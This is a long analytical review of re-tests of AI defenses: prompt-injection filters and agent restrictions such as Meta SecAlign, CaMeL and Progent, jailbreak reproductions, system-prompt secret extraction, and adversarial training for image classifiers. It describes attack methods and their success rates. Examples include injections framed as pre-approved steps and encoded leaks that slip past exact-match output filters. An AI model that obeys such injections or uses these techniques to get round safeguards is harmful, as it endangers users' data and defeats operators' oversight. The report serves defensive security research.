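Tests of prompt injection depend less on a judge's opinion, because a program can check whether the agent took a particular action. But the testers still choose the action, and the success rate varies with that choice. In tests by Chen and colleagues, revised injections meant to change Claude Sonnet 5's answer to the user succeeded in 40.57% of cases. Those meant to change something outside the conversation, such as a file or a message, succeeded in 7.90%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%.

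Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker harmless goals unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task. They chose harmless goals to test whether the model follows planted instructions at all, because a model might refuse a harmful instruction only because it recognizes the harm. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, a swarm succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 89% of these scenarios. On AgentDojo, where the goals are malicious, a variant of the same attack succeeded in 6 of 80 cases. That test also limited the attacker to 25 queries and left Google's external defenses on, so the type of goal explains only part of the difference.

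### How well published attacks reproduce

If rebuilding the same attack often gave different results, programming differences could explain some of the gaps in re-tests. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 30 published jailbreaks. AI agents read each paper, wrote the attack as a program and checked it against the paper's description. Fang and colleagues then ran the program on the same model and dataset as the original paper, with the original judge where possible.

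On average, the new success rates were 0.26 points above the published ones. Fourteen rose, fourteen fell and two stayed the same. The typical difference was about six points in either direction, and the extremes were 16 points below and 20 above. The average is biased slightly upward, because attacks that fell more than ten points short got a second round of repairs and attacks that overshot did not. Without these repairs, the new rates would have averaged one to two points below the published ones.

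These differences are much smaller than those in the re-tests of defenses. Nasr and colleagues raised attack success rates by 62 to 91 percentage points, which ordinary errors in rebuilding an attack can't explain. Results in attack papers should also hold up better than those in defense papers, because a better search can succeed where an earlier attack failed but can't undo an attack that worked.

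Attack success rates depended heavily on having the original code. Fang and colleagues compared versions of five attacks written from the paper alone with versions that also drew on the developers' code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, and one attack's rate was 48.6 points lower without it. A re-tester who rebuilds an attack from its description may therefore produce a weaker attack and report too small a gap.

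Even a faithful copy of an attack can give very different results on different models. With the same judge and dataset, the success rate of the jailbreak JAIL-CON-CIT ranged from 0% on GPT-OSS-120B to 100% on Qwen3-14B. Results also vary between attacks on the same model. Against GPT-5.1, the 30 attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but six never succeeded and the best reached 94%. A defense tested on one model with one or two attacks could therefore get almost any score.

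### Meta SecAlign from 2% to 96%

Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta researchers trained to ignore injected instructions, has received very different scores on AgentDojo and tests derived from it. Several of these scores come from Yang and colleagues, who compared it with their own defense, CoDeL.

| Tester | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Built-in | 2% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Built-in | 5% |
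| Yang and colleagues | Built-in, 48 cases | 6.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | The same 48, reworded by hand | 20.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | ASPI | 17.45% |
| Yang and colleagues | AutoDojo | 18.9% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Search, up to 800 queries | 96% |

The developers' result was reproducible, since the first three figures agree closely. The 5% represents four successes in 80 cases and the 6.2% represents three in 48, so chance could account for the differences.

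The judge explains little of the spread, because AgentDojo uses a program to check what the agent did. The choice of model or cases doesn't explain the largest difference either, because Nasr and colleagues ran the built-in attack and the search on the same model and the same 80 cases. The built-in attack succeeded in 5% of cases and the search in 96%. Half of the search's successes took 37 queries or fewer, so with a limit of 37 queries its success rate would have been about 48%.

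The three figures near 20% come from attacks with new wording but little or no search against this particular defense. ASPI's injections are fixed, although Yang and colleagues describe both ASPI and AutoDojo as adaptive. AutoDojo does revise its injections, but with far less feedback than the search had. The choice of model may also have lowered the rates, since the main comparison in the CoDeL paper applies Meta SecAlign's training to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The 18.9% therefore measures how often a moderately informed attacker succeeds with unfamiliar text, while the 96% measures how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

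Against undefended Llama 3.3 70B, the built-in attack succeeded 35% of the time and the search 100%. Meta SecAlign's training therefore lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points for the built-in attack and by 4 for the search.

### Whether a persistent attacker is the right standard

A filter's operator could object that a test with hundreds of queries sets the wrong standard. A filter is easy to add, and its purpose may be to make attacks harder, not impossible. Many attackers will give up or choose an easier target. An attacker who plants text on a web page often can't see how the agent responds, and so can't easily improve the text. The injections that Chen and colleagues collected from live websites support this objection. In their original form, they succeeded against current agents only 0.49% to 4.00% of the time. For an operator who mainly faces attacks like these, a rate of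 71% or 96% greatly overstates the present risk.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They assume that the attacker knows the design, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers, and has enough computing power that the test measures the defense and not the attacker's limits. They accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation. Encryption is secure in this way, since breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. They don't think a defense offers that kind of security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it within 24 hours. They still recommend filters as one part of a larger defense, because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks.

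The measurements support the reply more than the objection. The attackers in these tests had at most 800 queries per case, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries in a successful attack was 13 without a defense, 30 with Protect AI's filter and 46 with PIGuard. A few dozen extra automated queries will not deter many attackers. With either filter, the agent also completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without one.

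Attacks can also become easier after a defense is published. The swarm experiments show that a stronger attacking model, or one with a memory of what worked before, needs fewer queries for the same result. An attacker who can't observe the target may be able to practice on another copy of the same product and plant only the text that works.

The objection still holds where an operator can limit the number of tries, for example by closing an account after several blocked requests. In that case, the filter's developers should report how much extra effort they claim it demands of attackers, as some developers of output filters have done by running long campaigns with human attackers. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of tries. With a second curve for the undefended model, an operator could see how many more tries the filter forces an attacker to make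 and compare that with the number the system allows.

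## Which defenses kept their numbers

A defense can stay close to its reported accuracy when re-tested and still be weak. In Croce and Hein's tests, the 2018 CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues lost only three points of accuracy under attack, from 47.04% to 44.04%, but it gets more than half of the attacked images wrong. The Mądry group's model for handwritten digits lost even less, from 89.62% to 88.50%.

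A few other defenses have also lost little of their published robustness when re-tested. The way some of them work explains this, but others may have kept theirs mainly because nobody has attacked them hard.

### Why adversarial training has to recompute its attacks

Mądry and colleagues ran the attack again at every training step, against the model's current weights. Each step changes those weights, so an altered image that fooled the model earlier may no longer fool it, and one that failed earlier may now succeed. Training on a fixed set of attacks corrects the errors in that set but misses the new errors.

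A classifier with only two inputs shows the difference. Suppose it multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results, and is right when the total is above zero. Both pixels have the value 1, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.6. The lowest total the attacker can reach is

$$w_1+w_2-0.6\,(|w_1|+|w_2|).$$

With weights of 3 and −1, the total is 2 before the attack. The attack lowers the first pixel to 0.4 and raises the second to 1.6, which changes the total to −0.4 and makes the classifier wrong. The developer can store this altered image and train on it, or compute a new attack whenever the weights change.

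| Weights | Total, original image | Total, stored attack | Total, recomputed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1, before training | 2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| −1 and 3 | 2 | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Weights of 1 and 1 are better than weights of −1 and 3, since no permitted change can push their total below 0.8, while an attacker can defeat −1 and 3 by reversing the two changes. Only the recomputed attack shows this, because weights of −1 and 3 look best against the stored attack.

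Real networks have no such simple formula, so developers use PGD to search for the worst change. Nasr and colleagues write that only training on attacks optimized during the training itself has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it used. A model trained on changes of up to 8/255 per color value may therefore fail against larger changes or a rotated image.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unmodified images. Bunzel compared 184 models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture:

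| Images and limit | Average loss in points | Average loss, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit, a loss of 7.6 points means misclassifying about 12.5% of unmodified images instead of about 5%. The real loss may be larger, because some of the robust models, including the current CIFAR-10 leader, trained on far more images than the ordinary ones. But the ten most robust models have lost less, averaging 93.65% accuracy on unmodified images, compared with 87.49% for the whole list.

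### The same idea applied to agents

CoDeL, the agent defense by Yang and colleagues, also recomputes its attacks during training. In each round, a language model searches for injections that still work against the current agent, favoring those that take effect several steps after the agent reads them. The agent then trains on these injections. It gets one reward for refusing the injection and another for making progress on the user's task, so it can't score well by refusing everything.

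Experiments by Yang and colleagues support recomputing attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 36.4% without a defense. Training on AgentDojo's own fixed attacks lowered it to 9.7%, and training on newly found ones lowered it to 4.2%. After three rounds, the fixed attacks' success rate had fallen from 40.4% to 4.5%, so further training on them could add little. In another run, Yang and colleagues stopped training the agent but continued the search for attacks, and the search's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%.

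CoDeL doesn't seem to make the agent less useful. With no attack present, the agent completed 77.9% of its tasks, up from 63.2% before training. But this agent trained on AgentDojo, so some of the gain may come from practice on similar tasks. Attacks succeeded more often in two sets that the agent had not trained on, at 8.1% for AutoDojo and 12.4% for ASPI. Both sets use AgentDojo's simulated applications.

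All these figures come from CoDeL's own developers, so the 4.2% still needs an outside test, as Meta SecAlign's 2% did.

### What a proof adds

Even after many re-tests, a better attack could lower the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained model. A proof sets a limit on how far that accuracy can fall. A verifier can find this limit by calculating the range of values that each part of the network could take, instead of trying individual attacks.

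Suppose one pixel value must stay between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3. If the true class leads by three times the first value minus twice the second, its lead is at least $3\times0.4-2\times0.3=0.6$, so no permitted change can make the classifier wrong. In a larger network, the verifier uses interval bound propagation, which repeats this calculation layer by layer until it reaches the final scores.

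The calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones. Suppose a network copies the first pixel into two places and later subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but a verifier that tracks only each copy's range, 0.4 to 0.6, calculates a range of −0.2 to 0.2. These errors grow from layer to layer, which is why fast verifiers fail to certify many robust images. Developers can reduce the problem by training the network to keep the calculated ranges narrow.

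For the digit model mentioned earlier, which its developers trained for verification, the verified accuracy of 93.32% is close to the 93.96% that AutoAttack left, a difference of 64 images out of 10,000. The developers' higher figure fell on re-test because it came from a weaker attack, but no future attack can lower the verified one.

The model was only slightly less accurate on unmodified digits, classifying 98.38% correctly, compared with 99.48% for a model trained with TRADES. But the proof covers only the test images and only changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, so it doesn't apply to a digit that someone has tilted or drawn with a thicker pen. Handwritten digits are also an easy case. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that defenses with proofs could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may make large changes.

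### Restricting what an agent may do

Some developers of agent defenses put the guarantee outside the language model. They assume that an injection may fool the model, and they use ordinary software to limit what the agent can do afterwards. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds on a design with two language models known as the dual LLM pattern, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes. It works as follows:

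1. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs information from an email or a web page, the second model extracts it. This model can't use any tools.
4. Each piece of information carries a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against fixed rules.

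Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an attacker has hidden in the bill an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger. The program has no email step, and nothing written in the bill can add one. The program does have to get the account number from the bill, so the attacker could still supply a false one. But the label shows that the number came from an untrusted file, so a rule can require the user to approve the payment.

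CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within its threat model. Narisetty and colleagues cite these figures in their review, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent.

Nasr and colleagues, who left CaMeL out of the twelve-defense study, add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. Ma and colleagues, who did not help develop CaMeL, included it in their AutoDojo tests. It was the most effective of the ten defenses overall, but on four of the five models it caused the largest drop in tasks completed when there was no attack.

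CaMeL doesn't prevent every harm. Its developers showed two ways to leak information indirectly, including through errors that an attacker triggers on purpose. CaMeL also isn't meant to stop an injection that only makes a summary misleading. When an action has to depend on untrusted data, the user must approve the action, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who get many such requests may stop reading them.

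### Progent and its adaptive tests

Progent, by Shi and colleagues, is easier to add to an existing agent. It checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. Ordinary software does the checking, but a language model writes the rules from the user's request and can change them after seeing what the tools return. An attacker might therefore persuade this model to permit a harmful action.

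Narisetty and colleagues tried this in June 2026. They wrote an injection that presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved. The agent and the rule-writing model were both Qwen2.5-7B, and the test used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Application | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
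|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace results don't measure Progent's effect, because the standard attack failed there even without a defense. Without those results, the averages are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%. A real attacker could use whichever attack works better on each application, which raises Progent's overall average to at least 4.8%.

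The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it was probably weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the mild wording meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't run the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, so it's unclear how much of the 2.6% is due to Progent. They also tried only one hand-written template, on a small model. Their company builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

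In a second outside test, AutoDojo succeeded against Progent in 7.7% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, while the best of four earlier adaptive attacks reached 5.1%. DRIFT, another defense that limits an agent's actions, was easier to weaken. AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against it from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues attribute DRIFT's weakness to a language model inside it that judges whether text conflicts with the user's task, which makes that part of DRIFT similar to a filter.

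Usefulness fell in both studies. Narisetty and colleagues found that the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to about 26%, and that each task took about 15 times as many model calls. Ma and colleagues measured a loss of at most 7 points for Progent without an attack. DRIFT lost 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some of the security comes from limiting what the agent can do. When a user asks an agent to carry out everything on a to-do list, Progent and DRIFT often allow only tools that read data. This stops an injection from sending a message or moving money, but it also stops the agent from doing either when the list calls for it.

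Progent and CaMeL work best when an agent's actions have clear names and arguments. *INFUSE* (2026) tests defenses on an agent that writes free-form shell commands. The paper had to adapt Progent's rules and used only CaMeL's central principle, so it doesn't extend its conclusions to the original systems.

### An output filter with no recorded leaks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler restriction. A chatbot was given three secrets, including an access token, in its hidden instructions. An attacking model tried to extract them over up to 500 rounds, sending ten messages per round and building on those that had worked best. The chatbot and the attacker both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

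Each answer received 0.30 points for every secret it contained word for word, plus smaller amounts for the bot's name and for copied phrases. Five defenses reached a score of at least 0.9, meaning that the bot had given away all or nearly all of the protected text:

| Defense | Round in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal credentials | 49 |
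| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |

None of the five had reached 0.9 after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them look much better.

The output filter, which blocks any answer that contains text from the hidden instructions, leaked nothing. Deep and colleagues ran it three times alone and three times with all the other defenses, using 5,000 attacks per run. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 make 30,000.

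The number of attacks matters little, because the filter and the scoring program both look only for a secret's exact wording. The filter blocks answers that contain it, but neither program detects a secret that is spelled out letter by letter or encoded. The test would therefore report zero leaks even if the attacker obtained all three secrets in encoded form. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss encoded and reworded leaks. The attacking model also had little to learn from, since every attempt scored zero.

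The filter guarantees that the exact text of a secret won't appear in an answer. Like the proof for the digit model, this guarantee holds against any attacker but covers only a narrow goal. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, didn't measure how many ordinary answers the filter blocks. They also recommend keeping secrets out of the instructions.

When they combined all the defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10, which is too low for any answer to have contained a secret verbatim. This qualifies their conclusion that every defense relying on the model failed.

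### Strength or too little testing

The defenses that held up under re-testing don't depend on recognizing an attack. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to label images correctly whether or not someone has altered them, and CaMeL's interpreter applies the same rules to benign and malicious text. Detectors and injection filters have to distinguish attacks from ordinary inputs, and attackers have repeatedly found malicious inputs that these defenses classify as harmless. The claims for the successful defenses are also limited, such as robustness within a stated radius or protection against actions outside a fixed plan.

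The evidence that reported robustness holds up is strongest for adversarial training on images. Researchers have attacked these models for years with standard and custom methods, and the best known figures for ordinary versions have barely changed. The verified figure for the digit model doesn't depend on testing.

CaMeL and Progent have had far less testing. AutoDojo's attacker had little feedback, and it did much worse against PIGuard than the search by Nasr and colleagues, though the two tests used different models. A similar search might also raise the attack success rate against Progent well above 7.7%.

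CaMeL should still do better than a filter, because even an attacker with unlimited queries can't add a step to a program that the first model has already written. For attacks that need such a step, CaMeL's survival reflects real strength. Its resistance is much less certain when the attacker can reach the goal through steps the program already contains, such as by redirecting a payment to the wrong account.

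Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these designs on tasks where untrusted data partly determines what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues plan to try an attack that uses only permitted actions.

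## Turning the re-tests into a rate of survival

Readers often have to judge a new robustness claim before anyone has re-tested it. They can start with a base rate, the share of similar earlier claims that held up, and adjust it for the details of the new defense. The published re-tests support base rates from 0% to about 75%. The right one depends on what counts as holding up and which earlier defenses resemble the new one.

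### Three survival criteria

A survival criterion is the rule that says when a re-tested claim counts as having held up. Three simple ones are:

- No loss: the re-tested robust accuracy is at least as high as the reported one.
- Small loss: the gap is under 10 points.
- Better than the baseline: a model whose reported accuracy beat an established defense still beats it after the same attack on both.

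They give very different results for the 49 deterministic entries that Croce and Hein tested with AutoAttack. The baseline is the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues, so the last row covers only the 16 models with a higher reported accuracy at the same radius.

| Criterion | Survivors | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 1 of 49 | 2% | 0.05% to 11% |
| Small loss | 36 of 49 | 73% | 59% to 85% |
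| Better than the baseline | 9 of 16 | 56% | 30% to 80% |

The intervals allow only for chance, and they treat the entries as a random sample.

Requiring "no loss" for survival is too strict for most purposes. Alayrac and colleagues reported 56.30% robust accuracy for their model, and AutoAttack reduced it to 56.03%. That difference would hardly change anyone's choice of defense, yet the model counts as a failure. A model that survives can also fail later if someone develops a better attack.

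The 10-point cutoff for a small loss is arbitrary, but moving it a few points in either direction changes little:

| Largest loss allowed | Survivors of 49 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10 | 20% |
| 4 points | 25 | 51% |
| 7 points | 35 | 71% |
| 10 points | 36 | 73% |
| 20 points | 38 | 78% |

Few of the gaps lie between 7 and 20 points, so any cutoff in that range gives a rate of 71% to 78%. A reported figure can be expected to be right within 2 points only about one time in five. The rate is slightly lower when counted by paper instead of by entry. Of the 32 papers, 22 (69%, with an interval of 50% to 84%) had no entry that lost more than 10 points.

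"Better than the baseline" suits a reader who wants to know whether a new defense is an improvement. The comparison is valid only if both figures come from the same kind of test. A reader who compared other models' reported accuracies with the Mądry model's re-tested 44.04%, instead of its reported 47.04%, would include two more models, reported at 46.06% and 46.19%. Both fell below the Mądry model on re-test, so the rate would drop to 9 in 18.

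### Counts from the other re-tests

Researchers who designed attacks for particular defenses found far fewer survivors:

| Re-test | Defenses | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, image detectors | 10 | 0 |
| Athalye and colleagues, one conference | 9 | 2 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, varied image defenses | 13 | 0 |
| Croce, Gowal and colleagues, test-time image defenses | 9 | 0 |
| Mujkanovic and colleagues, graph defenses | 7 | 0 |
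| Zhan and colleagues, agent defenses | 8 | 0 |
| Nasr and colleagues, language-model defenses | 12 | 0 |

A defense counts as a survivor if it kept its reported robustness, except in two rows. The test-time defenses count if they were significantly more robust than a fixed model, and the eight agent defenses count if they kept the attack success rate below 50%.

The only two defenses that survived are forms of adversarial training. One is the method used to train the Mądry model, whose robust accuracy fell three points under AutoAttack two years later.

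Part of the contrast with 36 in 49 comes from the criterion, since AutoAttack also left only one survivor when no loss was allowed. But most of the contrast remains when small losses are allowed. The accuracies given earlier for defenses in the 13-defense study all fell by more than 10 points. In the language-model study, the attack success rate rose by at least 62 points for each of the eight defenses tested with the automated search.

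Some of the defenses that failed still gave a little protection. Tramèr and colleagues write that most, but not all, of the 13 defenses they re-tested failed to increase robustness even partially. The injection filter PIGuard also stopped some of the search's attacks.

For language models, a small loss of robustness can also mean that a defense never worked. When Ma and colleagues attacked ten defenses on GPT-4o-mini with AutoDojo, the attack success rate rose by less than 10 points for eight of them. The built-in attack had already succeeded 39% to 54% of the time against three of those eight, so counting all eight as survivors would overstate the survival rate at 80%. A fairer count includes only the five defenses that had held the built-in attack near zero. AutoDojo raised the success rate against all of those except Progent.

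### What a record of no survivors can rule out

Thirteen failures in a row don't prove that every such defense fails. If each defense survives with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ fail is $(1-p)^n$. The highest survival rate that would still produce such a record 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 13 defenses, the upper bound on the survival rate is 20.6%, so the results are consistent with about one defense in five surviving. Adding the 12 language-model defenses brings the number of failures to 25 and lowers the bound to 11.3%, assuming that image and language-model defenses survive at the same rate.

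The 25 defenses were not independent of one another, however. Pang and colleagues developed three of the 13 image defenses. Tramèr and colleagues tried to choose only one defense for each idea, but found afterwards that some failed in similar ways. Three of the four filters in the language-model study are small classifiers of the same type, trained on similar mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks, so once one had failed, the others were likely to fail too. Carlini and Tramèr worked on both studies, so both samples partly reflect their choices and skills.

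When failures are related, they provide less evidence than their number suggests:

| Independent draws that the 25 failures are worth | Upper bound on the survival rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 5 | 45% |

Nobody knows which row is right, and the bound applies only to defenses like those in the sample. With the nine defenses from the 2018 conference added, 2 of 34 survived, or 6%. Both survivors used adversarial training, so a sample with more defenses of that kind would have had a higher survival rate.

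### How selection biases the rate

Re-testers choose which defenses to attack, and they have reason to prefer ones that look likely to fail. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collection of image defenses for AI agents to attack, explains that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defense as a contribution. Published attack papers therefore tend to identify a new kind of failure that affects many defenses at once. A failed attack gives a researcher even less to publish.

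The effect can be large. Suppose that a share $s$ of the defenses under attack survive, that researchers publish every successful attack, and that they publish only a share $q$ of the failed ones. The survival rate in the literature is then

$$\frac{sq}{sq+(1-s)}.$$

If half of the defenses survive and researchers publish one failed attack in ten, the literature shows a survival rate of 9%.

*APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for agents, contains a small example of an unsuccessful attack being left out of reported results. Its developers tried AutoDojo with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash but omitted that setting from their reported adaptive tests because it improved little on the original attacks. The omission was sensible, since a weak attack reveals little about a defense, and they disclosed it in an appendix. But someone who collects only the reported results would miss the omitted test.

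Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they had selected, so selective reporting can't explain why none of the 13 survived. If half of comparable defenses survived re-testing and these 13 had been chosen at random, all 13 would fail in one of every 8,192 such studies on average.

Selecting defenses for variety probably matters more. Carlini and colleagues describe dozens of variants of adversarial training that differ in how they train the model but not in how an attacker would approach it. They included only one or a few, because an attack on one would very likely work on the others. That makes sense for studying attacks, but it removes most of the defenses that tend to survive. If 45 of a field's 60 variants of adversarial training survived, along with 4 of its 40 other defenses, the overall survival rate would be 49%. A study of one variant and 12 of the other defenses would find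 about two survivors in 13, or 15%.

Other kinds of selection can make the survival rate look too high. Croce and Hein couldn't get a model or code from several groups, whose defenses may have been weaker than average. If those groups had written ten more papers, the rate by paper would fall from 22 in 32 to 22 in 42, or 52%, if all ten defenses lost more than 10 points, and rise to 76% if all ten survived. Tramèr and colleagues likewise had source code for all 13 defenses they re-tested, either from the public release or on request.

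### How many defenses nobody has attacked

Carlini, Rando and colleagues also give the best available picture of how many image defenses exist. They searched almost all of the papers posted to a large preprint site over ten years and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| All papers | 612,495 |
| Possibly about adversarial examples | just over 10,000 |
| Possibly about a defense | 1,652 |
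| Diverse defenses with public code | 211 |
| Defenses they could run | 46 |

The language model GPT-4o selected the 1,652 papers, with instructions that tolerated many false positives, so the real number of defense papers is lower. The team then checked by hand which papers proposed a defense, had code and differed enough from the rest. They spent a few hours trying to run each one and failed with 165 of the 211, mostly because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. Outsiders therefore can't easily check most of these papers, though the team stresses that a failed run doesn't make a paper wrong.

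Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. They cite five attack papers, which cover 34 defenses, including the 10 detectors, 13 varied defenses and 9 test-time defenses in the table above. The list omits the defenses that Athalye and colleagues circumvented in 2018, so it is somewhat too short.

The 34 defenses that failed re-tests are about 2% of the 1,652 candidates, but that isn't a failure rate, because nobody has published a serious attack on most of the rest. The share that survives could be anywhere from almost none to about 98%, depending on how many of the untested defenses work. The re-tests therefore can't give a survival rate for published defenses as a whole, and a reader has to use the rate for a particular kind of defense.

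### A new variant of adversarial training

Suppose a paper proposes a variant of adversarial training and reports 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The developers used their own version of PGD and did not run AutoAttack.

The reader first needs a reference class, the group of earlier cases that most resemble the new one. Croce and Hein tested 19 models at this radius that used adversarial training or something close to it, not counting one whose main idea was a new loss. Fourteen of the 19 lost less than 6 points, averaging 3. The other five lost between 23 and 40 points, averaging 30.

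The chance of a small loss is therefore about 74%, with an interval of 49% to 91%. If the new defense resembles the 14 models with small losses, a re-test should find about 57% robust accuracy, and if it resembles the five with large losses, about 30%. The weighted average of 50% would be a poor prediction, because none of the 19 models lost between 6 and 23 points.

More detail about the defense can narrow this down. The five models with large losses were all trained on attacks made in a modified way, which suggests that a variant with ordinary training attacks is less likely to lose much. But that pattern was visible only after the re-test, and it has exceptions. Jang and colleagues trained a second network to generate the attacks, and their model lost only 2.5 points.

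A better check is the comparison described earlier, between Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and with the targeted DLR loss. The two results differed by more than 20 points for all five models with large losses and by less than 4 points for 13 of the 14 with small losses. Suppose the new paper's developers run both attacks and get a difference of 2 points. All 13 earlier models with such a small difference lost little on re-test. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary survivor and one imaginary failure, which gives

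$$\frac{13+1}{13+2}\approx 93\%.$$

If the difference were over 20 points, the same calculation would give $(0+1)/(5+2)$, or 14%.

The comparison also helps determine whether the new variant beats an older one. Of the 19 models, 15 had a reported accuracy above the Mądry model's, and nine of those stayed ahead on re-test. The difference between the two losses was below 4 points for all nine and larger for all six that fell behind.

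Using the 13 hand-picked defenses as the reference class would make the starting estimate $(0+1)/(13+2)$, or 7%, which is much too pessimistic for this claim. Those defenses were chosen to illustrate other ideas, and most of them don't rely on adversarial training.

### A new detection filter

Suppose a paper proposes a filter that detects injected instructions and reports that AgentDojo's built-in attack succeeds 30% of the time without the filter and 2% with it.

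The closest earlier cases to a filter that has to recognize an attack are the four filters in the language-model study, whose attack success rates all rose by more than 60 points. With the same small-sample correction, the chance of a small loss is $(0+1)/(4+2)$, or 17%. Including Carlini and Wagner's ten image detectors, which also tried to tell attacks from ordinary inputs, lowers the estimate to $(0+1)/(14+2)$, or 6%. The rate of 36 in 49 would suggest a 73% chance that the attack success rate stays below 12% on re-test, but it is a weaker guide because most of those 36 image models were trained to classify altered images correctly, a different task from recognizing an attack.

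Neither figure is precise, since three of the filters are so similar and images differ from text. An estimate of about one in ten is reasonable for an attacker who knows the defense and can make hundreds of tries. The likely attack success rate depends on the attacker:

| Attacker | Estimated success rate against the new filter | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the built-in attack | about 2% | Developers' own test |
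| Writes new text but learns only how often it works | 15% to 55% | Four filters tested with AutoDojo |
| Adapts to the filter's scores over hundreds of tries | 70% to 95% | Four filters in the study by Nasr and colleagues |

The middle row's rates are for GPT-4o-mini and the last row's are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a model that resists injections better on its own would have lower rates. The web-agent results of Zhang and colleagues agree in direction with the last row.

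Some safeguards for language models have a better record. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organization FAR.AI in July 2026, compares four leading models under identical conditions and estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, and $24 in Grok's weakest area.

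Two survivors out of four is compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. The test also covered complete commercial systems and had a price limit, so the result can't be assumed to hold for a new filter. It does show that some language-model safeguards can survive a re-test when the claim states how much an attacker may spend.

### Whether AI agents will make re-testing routine

Better base rates would require someone to attack many more defenses, including unremarkable ones, and to publish the failed attacks too. AI agents could make that practical. AutoAdvExBench measures how well they attack defenses, using 51 implementations of the 46 defenses that its developers could run.

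The agent receives the defense's code, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 images, and has to return the images altered within the usual limit. An attack succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half of what it was on the unmodified images. This standard is demanding for the attacker, because a model that drops from 90% to 46% would count as unbroken even if its developers had reported 80% accuracy under attack.

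In March 2025, the best agent in the tests by Carlini and colleagues broke 11 of the 51 implementations, or 21%. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked in four steps:

| Step | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Write a function that runs the defended classifier | 31 |
| Make that function give gradients | 22 |
| Run a one-step attack | 13 |
| Run an attack with many steps | 11 |

Most failures happened before the agent had a working attack, so the other 40 defenses can't count as survivors. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old programming library, because the agents kept calling functions it doesn't have. Carlini and colleagues also warn that some of their implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned, so an agent that breaks one has not necessarily broken the original defense.

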